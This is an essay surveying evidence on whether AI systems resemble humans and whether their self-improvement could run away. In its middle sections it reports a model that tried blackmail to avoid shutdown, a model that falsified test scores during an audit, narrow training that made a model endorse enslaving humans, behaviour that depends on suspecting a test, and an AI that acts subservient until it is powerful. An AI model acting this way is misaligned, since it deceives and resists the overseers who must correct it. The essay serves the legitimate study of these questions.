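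Carlsmith finds this more interesting than the claim that AIs will resemble us, but he doesn't think it leads where Hanson wants. Almost anybody is glad that the process which created them didn't create someone with other values, and beings who loved causing suffering would be glad too. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would approve after thinking it over. If we could have convinced Aristotle that slavery is wrong, he would have had reason to welcome its end. Hanson can't say much along these lines, because he denies that reasoning was the main cause of such changes. If the drift really would produce a future we'd find horrifying even after careful thought, Carlsmith says, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to want more control over human values as well. (He is uneasy about that conclusion, and gives Hanson credit for raising the problem.)

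One of Hanson's readers argued that human descendants are a safer bet because anything they come up with will be within the range of human minds and emotions, while digital minds have no such limit by default. Someone, again apparently Hanson, replied that the human range "seems plenty terrifying enough". That is true, but it doesn't show that the range for AIs is no worse.

Hanson has never really said how much difference would be too much. In 2008, Yudkowsky asked him which changes in values he would regard as a disaster. Hanson answered that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. He also gave a mild example of a change he could accept, in which ems are only slightly upset at dying because many recent copies of them live on. Carlsmith likewise complains that Hanson tends not to say how alien is too alien. Without an answer, it's hard to judge whether AIs that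 are "roughly" like humans would be close enough.

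## How human today's language models are

Hanson expects AIs to resemble us because they inherit our culture and because firms will choose systems that fit in among people. Researchers can now test parts of this claim on language models. They can measure behaviour directly, but evidence about inner workings and values is harder to get and interpret.

### Behaviour in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to build a language model that behaves like a person. They made the model, Centaur, by further training Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices.

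The researchers held back a tenth of the participants from training and had Centaur predict each of their choices from the ones before it. They scored it with the same logarithmic penalty that developers use in text prediction, where lower is better. Centaur's average penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Raising e to minus the average penalty gives the typical probability a model assigned to the choice a person actually made, which was 64% for Centaur, 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur also predicted people fairly well in some experiments unlike those in its training, including one with three slot machines instead of two.

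Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like them. Suppose a player picks the left of two slot machines 50 times and then the right one 50 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice gets 98 of the last 99 right, but if it played alone it would never switch. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, therefore let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back to it. In one game, the better machine became the worse one halfway through, and Centaur adapted only weakly or, in some runs, not at all. The base Llama model behaved more like the simulated learner used as the benchmark than Centaur did, although it was worse at predicting that learner. On a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur stuck to old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people do.

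Binz and colleagues had run tests of this kind too, with better results. In one game, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Centaur's average score was 54.1, close to the human average of 52.8, and it seemed to explore about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues used the same game and found that Centaur didn't respond to the number of remaining turns as people do. The two teams looked at different statistics, which may explain part of the conflict.

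Another criticism is that Centaur's predictions depend too little on the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu attribute much of its advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices. Researchers at Zhejiang University tested this on four tasks in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). When they removed the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they removed everything except the list of keys people had pressed, it still beat them on two. They also replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time, and Centaur still predicted the participants' real choices.

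This last test is less damaging than it looks. The transcript still showed a participant pressing other keys, and a human reading it would also have stopped expecting J. Centaur also predicted better with the proper instructions than without them. But its success doesn't show that it does the tasks as we do. Critics cited by Science (2025) note that it can recall far more digits than people can, and *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that it lacks even the most basic limits of human thinking.

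Centaur's makers trained it to imitate people, whereas companies train the models they sell to be useful. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how training for usefulness affects a model's resemblance to people. They assembled about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants, then compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained versions of the same models from three open model families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo.

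The post-trained version was worse at predicting people in almost every comparison, but only slightly. The loss is measured in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data. It averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. By convention, even 0.2 is a small effect.

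They are also growing, at least in the Qwen family, where the team compared four generations of instruction-following models:

| Generation | Average loss from post-training (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models, meanwhile, got better at predicting people with each generation.

After post-training, a model's top guess matches the human choice less often, so the mismatch isn't just a result of models answering more predictably than people. The losses are largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up the rules of thumb and biases in human reasoning, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

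This is a problem for Hanson's argument from jobs. Developers use post-training to fit a model to what customers want, which is very close to the selection he describes, but on this measure it makes models less like people. Customers who want a correct answer don't want the usual human mistakes. Post-training still makes models much easier to work with, because they carry out requests that a base model may just continue as text. Training can therefore make a model better suited to a human job while making it less like the person who used to do it.

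### What researchers find inside

Claude, Anthropic's language model, can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Anthropic's researchers traced how one version does this, and *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises their findings. One calculation estimates the sum while another, running in parallel, works out its last digit exactly. If the first gives a range of 88 to 97, for example, and the second gives a 5, only 95 fits. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the 1.

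Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the full study. The researchers' method for tracing the model's computation is slow, and even on short prompts it captures only a fraction of that computation.

People also give false accounts of their own thinking. In experiments on "choice blindness", people often justify a choice they didn't make after an experimenter secretly switches the options. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see a similar mismatch between what Claude does and what it reports. They add that humans can describe their thinking fairly well when it is slow and step by step. A person who has just carried a 1 usually knows it. Claude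 adds too fast for that comparison to be quite fair. Its addition is perhaps closer to how we recognise a face, which we can't explain well either. But the essay *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* rightly warns against stopping at the fact that both make errors. The pattern of errors matters more, and few people would misdescribe how they had added two numbers.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a closer likeness between Claude and humans. They described something in Claude similar to what global workspace theory proposes for the brain. According to that theory, specialised systems in the brain do most of their work separately and unconsciously, and a small shared channel, the workspace, makes selected information available to all of them. We can talk about that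 information and reason with it.

They began by looking for information that Claude could put into words. Each layer of a language model adds to a long list of numbers that it passes on to the next. Let h_ℓ be the list at layer ℓ, and h_final the list at the last layer, which determines the next token. The researchers calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The derivative measures how much a small change at layer ℓ would change the final list, at that point in the text and at later points. They averaged it over a thousand prompts to separate what the model generally tends to produce from what it happens to produce in one sentence. Multiplying h_ℓ by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token. The top few tokens roughly indicate what the model has "in mind" at that layer.

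Changing these patterns changes Claude's reasoning. When researchers gave it a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, a pattern for "spider" appeared inside the model, though the text didn't contain the word. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" made Claude answer 6 instead of 8. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a similar test with questions about France. Swapping the "France" pattern for the "China" one changed the capital to Beijing, the continent to Asia, the language to Chinese and the currency to the yuan, so all four calculations used the same piece of information.

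Most of what Claude does bypasses this workspace. If it is reading Spanish and researchers change "Spanish" to "French" in the workspace, it says the text is French but can still continue it in fluent Spanish. If they remove the workspace's contents, it still writes fluently, but its success at multi-step reasoning drops almost to zero. Telling Claude not to think about something makes the thought more active than if nobody had mentioned it, as happens with people who try not to think of a white bear.

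Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory for human brains, call the finding a landmark but list large differences. A brain keeps a thought going by sending signals in loops, whereas information passes through Claude's layers in one direction for each token. Claude's workspace seems to hold around 25 concepts at once, against three or four items in most estimates of human working memory, though many of the 25 overlap and a later analysis puts the number of separate ideas nearer six. Claude has no body, and it doesn't form lasting memories from a conversation. Its workspace consists almost entirely of words, though the method would exaggerate this because it can find only concepts that match a single token.

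Nobody designed the workspace, and it appears in the base model before post-training. Anthropic suspects that it is a general solution for flexible reasoning. If so, an AI that had never seen human writing might develop one too, and the resemblance to humans, though real, would owe little to human culture.

Comparisons with brain scans are weaker evidence. Binz and colleagues scanned 94 people playing a decision game and used a simple statistical model to predict activity in each brain region from Centaur's internal numbers. These predictions were better than those from plain Llama's numbers, although Centaur's training had included no brain data. In a second test, five people each read 1,000 short sentences. Centaur's extra training raised the correlation with their brain activity by about 0.007, which was barely distinguishable from chance. Two systems can also carry similar information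 but use it quite differently.

### Narrow training, broad effects

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes the best-known experiment on the values of language models. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming examples in which the answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. Afterwards the model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, giving dangerous advice and saying that AIs should enslave humans. It did so in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

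Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found an internal pattern that is most active on text quoting morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, training on sabotaged code makes the model more likely to play the sort of character who would write such code.

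The result partly supports the idea that models have learned a human-like link between traits. In human writing, someone who secretly sabotages a client's software is probably unpleasant in other ways too, and the model generalised in the same way. It also distinguished malice from teaching, as a human would. But a programmer who spent a few weeks writing insecure code wouldn't usually start recommending the enslavement of humanity. The model seems to have learned which human traits go together without holding any of them firmly.

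Anthropic's workspace study found traces of the same thing in a model trained in a way that led it to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary programming requests, the model's workspace contained "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud", even when its output looked unremarkable.

Training can also make a model more honest. Researchers trained a model only on what it would say if interrupted during a task and asked to reflect on its decisions, not on how to act in the task. It then behaved less dishonestly in uninterrupted tasks, and patterns for words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its internal workspace. Removing those patterns mostly undid the improvement, so they helped cause it. The training changed more than the model's wording, though a model's conduct is easier to change in either direction than most people's character.

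Another test concerned what Claude does when it suspects a trick. In an invented scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email, learns that an executive plans to shut it down, and discovers that he is having an affair. Claude never blackmailed him, but early on, its workspace contained "fake" and "fictional". When researchers suppressed such patterns, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail.

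People also behave better when they think somebody is watching, and Hanson could fairly say that this is why we have courts. But he relies on owners to test their AIs, and owners learn less from a test if the AI can often recognise it.

### Predicting people and being one

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even very good imitation reveals little about what a model is like inside. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each individual drunk in a bar. This doesn't make her drunk. If it did, she would think less clearly, confuse one drunk with another, and make worse predictions, so training that rewards accurate predictions would keep her sober.

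Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that becoming angry is the easiest way for a language model to predict anger. People often predict a friend by imagining themselves in the friend's position, which works because both have the same kind of brain. A language model starts from random weights, with no human brain as a template, and has to predict a huge range of different writers. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that its human behaviour is a mask, with something unknown and not very human behind it.

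Their argument is strong for states like drunkenness, which would get in the way of prediction, but other human traits help with it. An actress who had to predict chess players' moves would do well to learn chess, and then she really could play. Dehaene and Naccache mention a model trained only on written chess moves that developed an internal map of the board and an estimate of the opponent's strength. Predicting people can therefore require some of their abilities and concepts, even if it doesn't require their moods or desires.

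Claude's concepts look fairly human in this sense. When Anthropic asked it for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same internal patterns for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. They led to a pattern for largeness, which Claude then put into the language of the question. It would be hard to predict so much human writing without similar concepts, but having them doesn't show that Claude shares human values.

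Post-training complicates the comparison with an actress. In one example, a user mentions having taken a dose of medicine without seeming to realise that it is dangerous. While the base model reads the message, its workspace mostly contains guesses about the user. In the post-trained model, the workspace contains "WARNING" and "dangerous" before the model begins to reply. The base model resembles an actress who can play anyone. After post-training, one role seems to affect how the model reads and reasons as well as what it says. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a good actress also reads a script as her character would, and these experiments can't rule that out.

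Whether the role is stable may matter more to people who have to live with such systems. Emergent misalignment suggests that a modest amount of the wrong training can change the role. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that biologists don't fully know why humans evolved the values we have, so developers don't know how to reproduce them.

### Whether models are becoming less like us

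Roundtable's *AI Capability isn't Humanness*, a post by three cognitive scientists, predicts that AI systems will become less human-like as they scale. Humans think with little working memory, learn from a small amount of information that gets past their attention, and often have to act quickly. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read, process all of the text in front of them at once, and can keep growing. The authors argue that a larger model doesn't acquire our limits, so it has no reason to acquire our ways of coping with them. They also cite studies in which newer or larger models didn't necessarily agree with people more. (Their company sells a service that checks whether a web user is human, so they have a commercial interest in the difference.)

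They make a good case that scaling won't remove these differences, but a weaker one that scaling makes models less human-like overall. From one generation to the next, the Qwen base models became better at predicting people. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shares more than twice the proportion of its internal concepts across languages that a smaller model does, though this shows only that its concepts are more general, not that they are closer to ours. The evidence suggests that post-training is the main reason models' behaviour is becoming less human-like.

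Reinforcement learning with automatic checks is a plausible cause of the lost resemblance to humans. Models trained to reason lost slightly more resemblance than those trained to follow instructions. But these categories mix several kinds of training, and image training reduced resemblance too, so Binz and colleagues can't tell how much reinforcement learning contributes. Their study also covers only open models, so it doesn't show how much resemblance the leading commercial ones have lost.

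Further training can increase or reduce resemblance, depending on what developers train for. Centaur got better at predicting people even on tasks left out of its training, by an average of 0.28 on the same scale. But few customers will pay for an AI accountant that makes typical human mistakes, so more training on automatically checked tasks will probably widen the gap in behaviour, though nobody has yet isolated that effect.

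### Which of Hanson's claims hold up

Hanson's best-supported claim is that AIs inherit human culture. Language models have learned our languages, many of our concepts, and even our usual explanation of how to add. Each generation of base models still seems to learn more of our behaviour. Yudkowsky's 2008 picture of a hand-coded AI doesn't fit these systems.

Hanson's argument from jobs holds for models' social role but only partly for their behaviour. Developers do adapt models to work with people, but the same stage of training makes the models slightly worse matches for how people choose and reason. This is compatible with his essays, which claim only a rough likeness. If the gap keeps widening, however, the likeness will come more from the text models are first trained on than from the market pressure he emphasises.

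There is much less evidence for his claim that AIs will come to value what we value. Models can represent honesty and act on it, but a small amount of training can turn them towards deceit, and some of their good behaviour depends on suspecting that they are being tested. His comparison with human employees also needs changing, in a way that partly helps his case, because a developer can now read some of what a model is thinking. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system but instead edited a file of the system's test scores. As it typed the false numbers, its workspace contained the word "manipulation".

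## Whether a fast takeoff implies an unfamiliar mind

In Quillette, Hanson describes the fear of foom as a fear that an AI's abilities will explode and that "just as fast" its priorities will shift until it no longer cares whether we live. He thinks both changes are unlikely. They are also separate, so anyone who expects the first to bring the second needs to explain why.

### What speed could do to resemblance

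If every generation of AI loses a small share of the human traits it received, the total loss after fifty generations is the same whether they take fifty years or fifty days. A fast takeoff would make the resemblance fade sooner, but it would produce a stranger mind only if each generation lost more or there were more generations than in a slow takeoff.

In a fast takeoff, each generation of AI might lose more of its likeness to humans because there is less time for testing. Say customers need three months to notice that a new AI bookkeeper hides awkward figures. If developers release a new generation once a year, they hear about the fault before they build the next one. If they release one every day, about 90 generations are out before the market can reject any of them. A fast-improving AI also has to change more each month, and it may replace human ways of thinking as it does. If it moves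 far enough ahead of humans, it no longer needs them as partners, so it has less reason to stay understandable to them.

Gradual growth gives people more chances to correct mistakes. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Hanson doubts that all influence over an AI's values must come early. He suggests people might have a long period to respond to what AIs do and reward the behaviour they like. In a comment on his forum repost of the essay, Vasco Grilo quotes Maarten Boudry, who compares AIs to dogs. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce and have mostly chosen friendly ones. Boudry considers AIs still domesticated because humans likewise decide which ones to develop and release.

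The comparison with domestication is better evidence that AIs will be tame than that they will be human-like, since dogs are friendly without being much like people. It also holds only while humans choose which AIs to build. If AIs began choosing their successors, the domestication would end even if progress stayed slow.

Speed and resemblance can combine in four ways:

| | Human-like | Unfamiliar |
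|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Copied human minds whose economy doubles every month | One AI that redesigns itself within weeks |
| **Slow** | Many firms' AIs taking over human jobs over decades | AIs whose values drift over many generations |

### Fast and human-like: the em economy

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, works out what would happen if brain emulations ("ems") arrived well before any other human-level AI. An employer could train one em for a job and copy it a million times. Hanson estimates that the economy would double every few weeks ("roughly every month or so" in the *Introduction*). He bases this on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and on the jumps in growth rate between past growth modes.

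Hanson's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) explains where the speed comes from. Farmers could raise more children, but they had a limited amount of good land. We can build machines quickly, but we can't produce skilled workers nearly as fast, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. A textbook formula shows the effect. With K for capital, L for labour and Y for output, and with wages making up two-thirds of income,

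Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Doubling the machines alone raises output by only 26%, while doubling both machines and workers doubles output each time. Factories that make computers for ems are in effect making workers, so growth can continue at this pace until land or raw materials run short.

The estimate depends on the assumption that factories can multiply that fast. A new chip plant now takes years to build, although a commenter at Econlib (2016) found monthly doubling perfectly reasonable for computer hardware, electricity and real estate. Even if the em economy doubled only once a year, its growth rate would still be 15 times ours.

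Hanson thinks ems would stay human. He assumes that brains will still be poorly understood, so engineers could make only a modest set of tweaks. Ems might lose some of their interest in art, sex or parenting, but he thinks they probably wouldn't lose any major human ability altogether.

The values of ems (emulated human brains) could still change a lot through selection. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to em jobs, about one in eight million people today. The economist Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib (2016) why they wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans. Hanson's description partly fits this, since his typical em is a workaholic who willingly makes copies that do a few hours' work and then end. Such ems would have human brains but an attitude to death that is rare among us.

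The em economy is only a partial answer to Yudkowsky. It shows that an economy can take off without strange minds, but each em remains near the human range, so it doesn't show that a single mind could become superintelligent and stay familiar. Speed makes the answer somewhat stronger, because Hanson's typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed. A team of them could do in a day what would take an equally able human team 2.7 years of non-stop work.

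Hanson estimates that the em era would also be short, lasting a year or two, after which "something even stranger may follow". Two years of monthly doubling would make the economy about 17 million times larger. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he considers how long other kinds of AI would take to reach human level after ems arrived. If that still required ten economic doublings, it would take ten months in an economy that doubled monthly, instead of 150 years.

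### Fast and unfamiliar: foom

The many rounds of redesign in Yudkowsky's foom are a good reason to expect strange inner workings. But a commenter on Hanson's *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* points out that if it is very hard to give an AI the goals its makers intend, as Yudkowsky thinks, the first superhuman AI should find it hard too. It might then refuse to build a better successor that could turn out to want something else.

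An AI may be reluctant to improve itself if doing so could change its goals, but this doesn't rule out foom. The AI could begin with improvements that leave its goals alone, such as getting more computers. It might understand its goals better than its makers did, and so be better able to preserve them. It might also be careless, or hurry because it fears a rival. A careful AI would keep its values through a foom, so only a careless one would end up with strange values because of the speed.

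Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on what happens when an AI gains power. In a passage Hanson quotes, they say it "may act subservient while it's young and dumb". Once it can get whatever it wants, they expect it to find its own substitute for serving us, much as humans who like sugar invented sucralose. This could happen without any change in the AI's preferences, because new options would let it act on preferences that its earlier work never revealed.

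Readers of the repost disagreed about whether developers could predict such surprises. Falk Lieder thought they could, because any mind with limited computing power has to rely on rough signs that it has achieved something useful, and new inventions can produce those signs. Erich Grunewald replied that this reasoning works for ice cream but not for poetry, chess or monasteries, which nobody could have predicted from natural selection. If Grunewald is right, a slow takeoff would give people more time to notice surprises but wouldn't prevent them. Some might appear only when an AI had become too powerful to correct.

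### Slow and human-like: Hanson's near term

Hanson expects many firms to bring in AIs job by job over decades. If a bookkeeping AI made a mistake, for example, an auditor would complain and the developer would fix it in the next version. Hanson's argument also seems to require that learning by imitation keeps AIs tied to human values while humans remain a large part of the economy, a condition added by one commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*.

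How long that lasts depends on speed. Suppose AIs do 1% of all work today. If their share doubles every five years, they will do half the work in about 28 years, and a developer who releases one generation a year will have had 28 chances to respond to complaints. If the share doubles every month, AIs will do half the work in under six months, before the next annual release. (People might remain important as customers and owners for longer.)

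### Slow and unfamiliar: value drift

Value drift is a gradual, unplanned change in what a population cares about. Hanson's *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) roughly estimates how fast it could happen even without AI. Over the last 100,000 years, human culture has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to rise more than 50-fold within the next century or so. Some people alive today might then live to come into conflict with their changed descendants.

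Among AIs, competition could bring about such a change even if no individual AI ever changed its mind. Suppose 1% of AIs care nothing for beauty. They spend nothing on it, so they multiply 10% faster in each generation than the others. After n generations, the ratio of AIs that don't care to AIs that do is

(1/99) × 1.1ⁿ

The two groups are equal in number after about 48 generations, which would take about 48 years at one generation a year, or four years at one a month. Each generation would look much like the last.

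In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson argues that competition would be strong because copying digital minds would push wages down to subsistence. He sees an advantage in this, since stronger selection might correct cultural drift, in which cultures wander into habits that harm their own survival, such as having too few children. But the values that help AIs survive need not be ones we would recognise as ours.

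Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a conversation between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace. Grace worried about AIs that just want to make a profit, and Hanson answered that people already want that. Grace thought people want profit mostly as a means to other things, such as being liked. Hanson said AIs would probably want to be liked too, for similar reasons. Grace's distinction matters because competition rewards an AI for making money whether or not it cares about anything else.

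Hanson complains that people worry far more about changed AIs than about changed humans, but can't explain why changed humans would still share more of our values. One commenter on the recorded conversation answers that the brain's structure and growth limit what a child can learn to want, and that every human generation starts again from nearly the same genes. Language models have a constraint a little like this as long as developers train each new base model on human writing. An AI that learned mainly from its predecessor's output would lose that constraint, and small losses could then add up over generations.

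### What evidence about one can show about the other

A fast or slow takeoff could produce either a familiar or an unfamiliar mind, so speed doesn't logically imply strangeness. A fast takeoff may still make an unfamiliar mind more likely, because it leaves less time for testing and could make human partners unnecessary sooner.

The human traits of today's models are evidence against an alien foom only if the system that takes off inherits them. Suppose it has an 80% chance of being recognisably human-like if it does inherit them, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If inheritance is 90% likely, the overall chance that it will be human-like is 73%. If inheritance is only 20% likely, the overall chance is 24%. Better measurements of today's models wouldn't settle which estimate of inheritance is closer, because that depends on what kind of system takes off. Even if we knew whether that system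 would resemble us, we would learn little about whether the takeoff will be sudden.

Rapid progress is evidence against human-like AI only if redesign or further training erases human traits. Running the same model on faster chips, or in a million copies, lets it do much more without changing its weights. Training it further on automatically checked tasks, however, may well make its behaviour less like ours.

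A defender of foom can therefore accept most of what Hanson says about near-term AI. An AI bookkeeper could be human-like in every way a customer can check and still have little in common with the system that takes off. Byrnes can make this argument most easily because he expects that system to use a different learning algorithm. Someone who expects language models to take off has to explain when the human traits disappear, or why they were only ever surface behaviour.

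Hanson himself predicts very fast growth, but he can't easily accept that one project will capture all of it. His reasons for expecting familiar AIs depend on customers, rivals and courts, which such a project could ignore. He also doubts that clock time matters much compared with how much the creatures involved experience, so ten doublings in ten months needn't be worse than ten doublings in 150 years.

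This makes sense for ems, who would live through centuries in those months, but less sense for ordinary humans, who would still think and act at normal speed. A two-year lawsuit would last through 24 doublings of an em economy. Hanson himself says that people's hopes of retiring on their investments are "far from assured" if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years do now.

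## How strong the self-improvement loop is

Yudkowsky's case for foom depends on how much each improvement to an AI adds to the next and how long each round of improvement takes. He had no measurements of either. In 2026 several researchers modelled today's loop, in which AI helps people develop its successor, and the leading companies began to publish figures on how much of their research AI does.

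### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without more human researchers or computer chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stricter sense of unbounded growth in a finite time.

Their main variable is algorithmic efficiency, which is high when developers need little computing power to train a model of a given ability. Matching the text prediction of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, took about 700 times less computing in 2026 than it did at the time. More efficient algorithms produce a better AI on the same chips, and the better AI can help to find the next improvement. Acceleration sustains itself if

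d + s × c > 1

Here, a 1% increase in efficiency raises the yearly amount of improvement by d% if nothing else changes. A 1% increase in AI ability raises it by s%, and a 1% increase in efficiency raises ability by c%.

The term d accounts for diminishing returns. Suppose d is 0.5 and efficiency quadruples. Researchers find twice as much improvement a year, but they add it to a level of efficiency that is four times as high, so the growth rate halves. In industries from farming to semiconductors, d is well below 1, and steady progress has needed more and more researchers. If AI's help, s × c, adds 0.7, the total is 1.2, and the growth rate rises by about 32% when efficiency quadruples.

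To get numbers, Cunningham and colleagues assume that human staff, AI and experiments combine into a single amount of research effort. The condition then becomes

r × u × c > 1

The return to research, r, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, as long as growth is steady. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set r at 1. For ability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests. Models trained with e times (about 2.7 times) as much computing power have scored about 6.5 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, which makes c 6.5. That leaves u, the proportion by which one more index point raises research effort. It has to be more than

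1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) = 0.15

So a model that is one point better would have to make its developer's research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured u properly, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

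With u at about 0.087, r × u × c is 0.56, so each gain leads to another 56% as large. The series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original gain. Progress would be much faster than without AI, but it would slow down if companies stopped adding people and chips.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. The tripling of efficiency is an estimate for text prediction only, and one estimate for the whole development process is tenfold a year. That would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, below the 9% figure. But Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points is only about 4% a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. The claim that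 it is getting stronger is safer than the claim that it can't yet sustain itself.

### What can hold the loop back

The condition could hold today and fail next year, because u falls when the research runs short of something that better AI can't supply. The most important possible shortage is of computing power for experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs, and most of the rest on experiments. If an idea takes one week to program and three weeks to test, an AI that programs it instantly cuts the total from four weeks to three. A smarter AI can't reduce that further unless it can also make do with fewer or smaller tests.

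*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also considers this bottleneck. Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They say the limited data suggest that software improvements alone couldn't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It's unclear whether they do. A trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one, but researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small trials.

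Human attention can also run short. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces so much code at Anthropic that people's ability to review it has become the constraint.

AI may also improve some parts of the work much more than others. As with Hanson's job that needs ten skills, speeding up one part does little once the others take up most of the time. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts that stall until AI gets better at the slower parts. AI should help most with tasks whose results take few resources to check, such as speeding up existing code, and least with tasks whose results take many, such as designing a new network.

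Some algorithms help only in very large training runs. If most recent advances are of this kind, better algorithms could do less on a fixed stock of chips than the past decade's progress suggests. Data may also run short, although AI systems can generate some of their own training data in mathematics and programming.

More money can loosen several of these constraints. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for chips and data, which make better AI. But this loop is slower, and it depends on construction and local politics. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition in America led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects.

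### What full automation could trigger

Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean years of AI progress in months or less. They consider the case where AI does all the research. Doubling efficiency would then roughly double the number of AI researchers the same chips could run, so u × c would be 1. Progress would accelerate whenever r was above 1.

For r they use estimates from three areas of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and in two of the three areas the 90% range includes values below 1. At the average of the central estimates, every doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. Efficiency now doubles about every four and a half months, so nine doublings would take

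4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then AI would be improving more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of current progress would take about five weeks.

An AI workforce could be far larger than the human one at leading AI companies, which employ thousands of researchers. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Chan and colleagues estimate that this would equal the work of at least two million top researchers, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models.

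They think such an explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. They also fear that dangers such as engineered viruses would grow faster than defences, which often depend on slow physical work like making and distributing vaccines. People might lose the skills and opportunities to notice faults in the AIs doing the research, and a faulty AI could then corrupt its successors. A state or company with a modest lead might also become too powerful for anyone to restrain. They want governments to require companies to report how much of their research AI does, and to prepare in advance ways to limit the speed of that research.

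They call their evidence preliminary, and the 17-month estimate rests on favourable assumptions. It starts from full automation, which hasn't happened, and leaves out shortages of data and computing power. The estimates of r also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so they are probably too high for a world with a fixed number of chips.

### Generation time

If the doublings continue, the same calculation implies that infinitely many would fit into about 19 months (4.5 ÷ 0.24). Chan and colleagues don't believe this would happen. The result is already implausible by the ninth doubling, which would take only about two weeks, while a large training run can take three months or more.

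Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows where the infinity comes from. Many models use an equation such as

dA/dt = kAᵖ

where A is the AI's ability. If p is greater than 1, A reaches infinity on a definite date. But the equation assumes that every improvement immediately helps to make the next one. In practice, somebody or something has to design, train and test a better AI before it can do any research, so the generation time is never zero.

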